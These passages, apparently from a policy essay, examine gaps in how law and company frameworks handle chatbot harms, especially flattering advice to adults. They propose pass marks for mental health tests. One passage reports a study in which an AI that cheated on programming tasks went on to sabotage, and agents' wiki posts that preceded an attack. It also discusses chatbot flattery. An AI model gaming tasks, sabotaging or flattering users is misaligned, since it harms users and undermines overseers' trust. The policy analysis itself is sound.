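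Consumer law mostly applies after people have been hurt, and it often requires them to prove what caused the harm. That is very hard with suicide, delusions or a ruined marriage, and harder still when the user was pleased with the chatbot's advice. A company may therefore pay for only a small part of the damage its chatbot does, which weakens its reason to prevent the rest.

Companion laws also focus on children and suicide, and the frontier frameworks on disasters. Neither gives much protection to an adult who gets flattering medical or financial advice from a general-purpose assistant, although ordinary product liability may help. Developers can test for such faults before release, and some do, but the rules described here don't define what score counts as a failure.

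The division could also hide connections between small and severe faults. In MacDiarmid's experiment, cheating on ordinary programming tasks led to sabotage, and the wiki posts by OpenAI's agents came weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A company that treats minor misconduct purely as a product issue may not pass such warnings to the people responsible for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's new reporting process should help with agents. Warnings about flattery may be less useful, because there is only weak evidence that flattery leads to worse behaviour.

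Companies could keep the two systems separate and still set a pass mark in both. A developer might run its mental health tests under product policy, with different staff and much lower thresholds for harm, and commit in advance to delaying the release of any model that fails. This would take less work than testing for flattery under the procedures for biological weapons, and it would protect users more than publishing a score in a system card.
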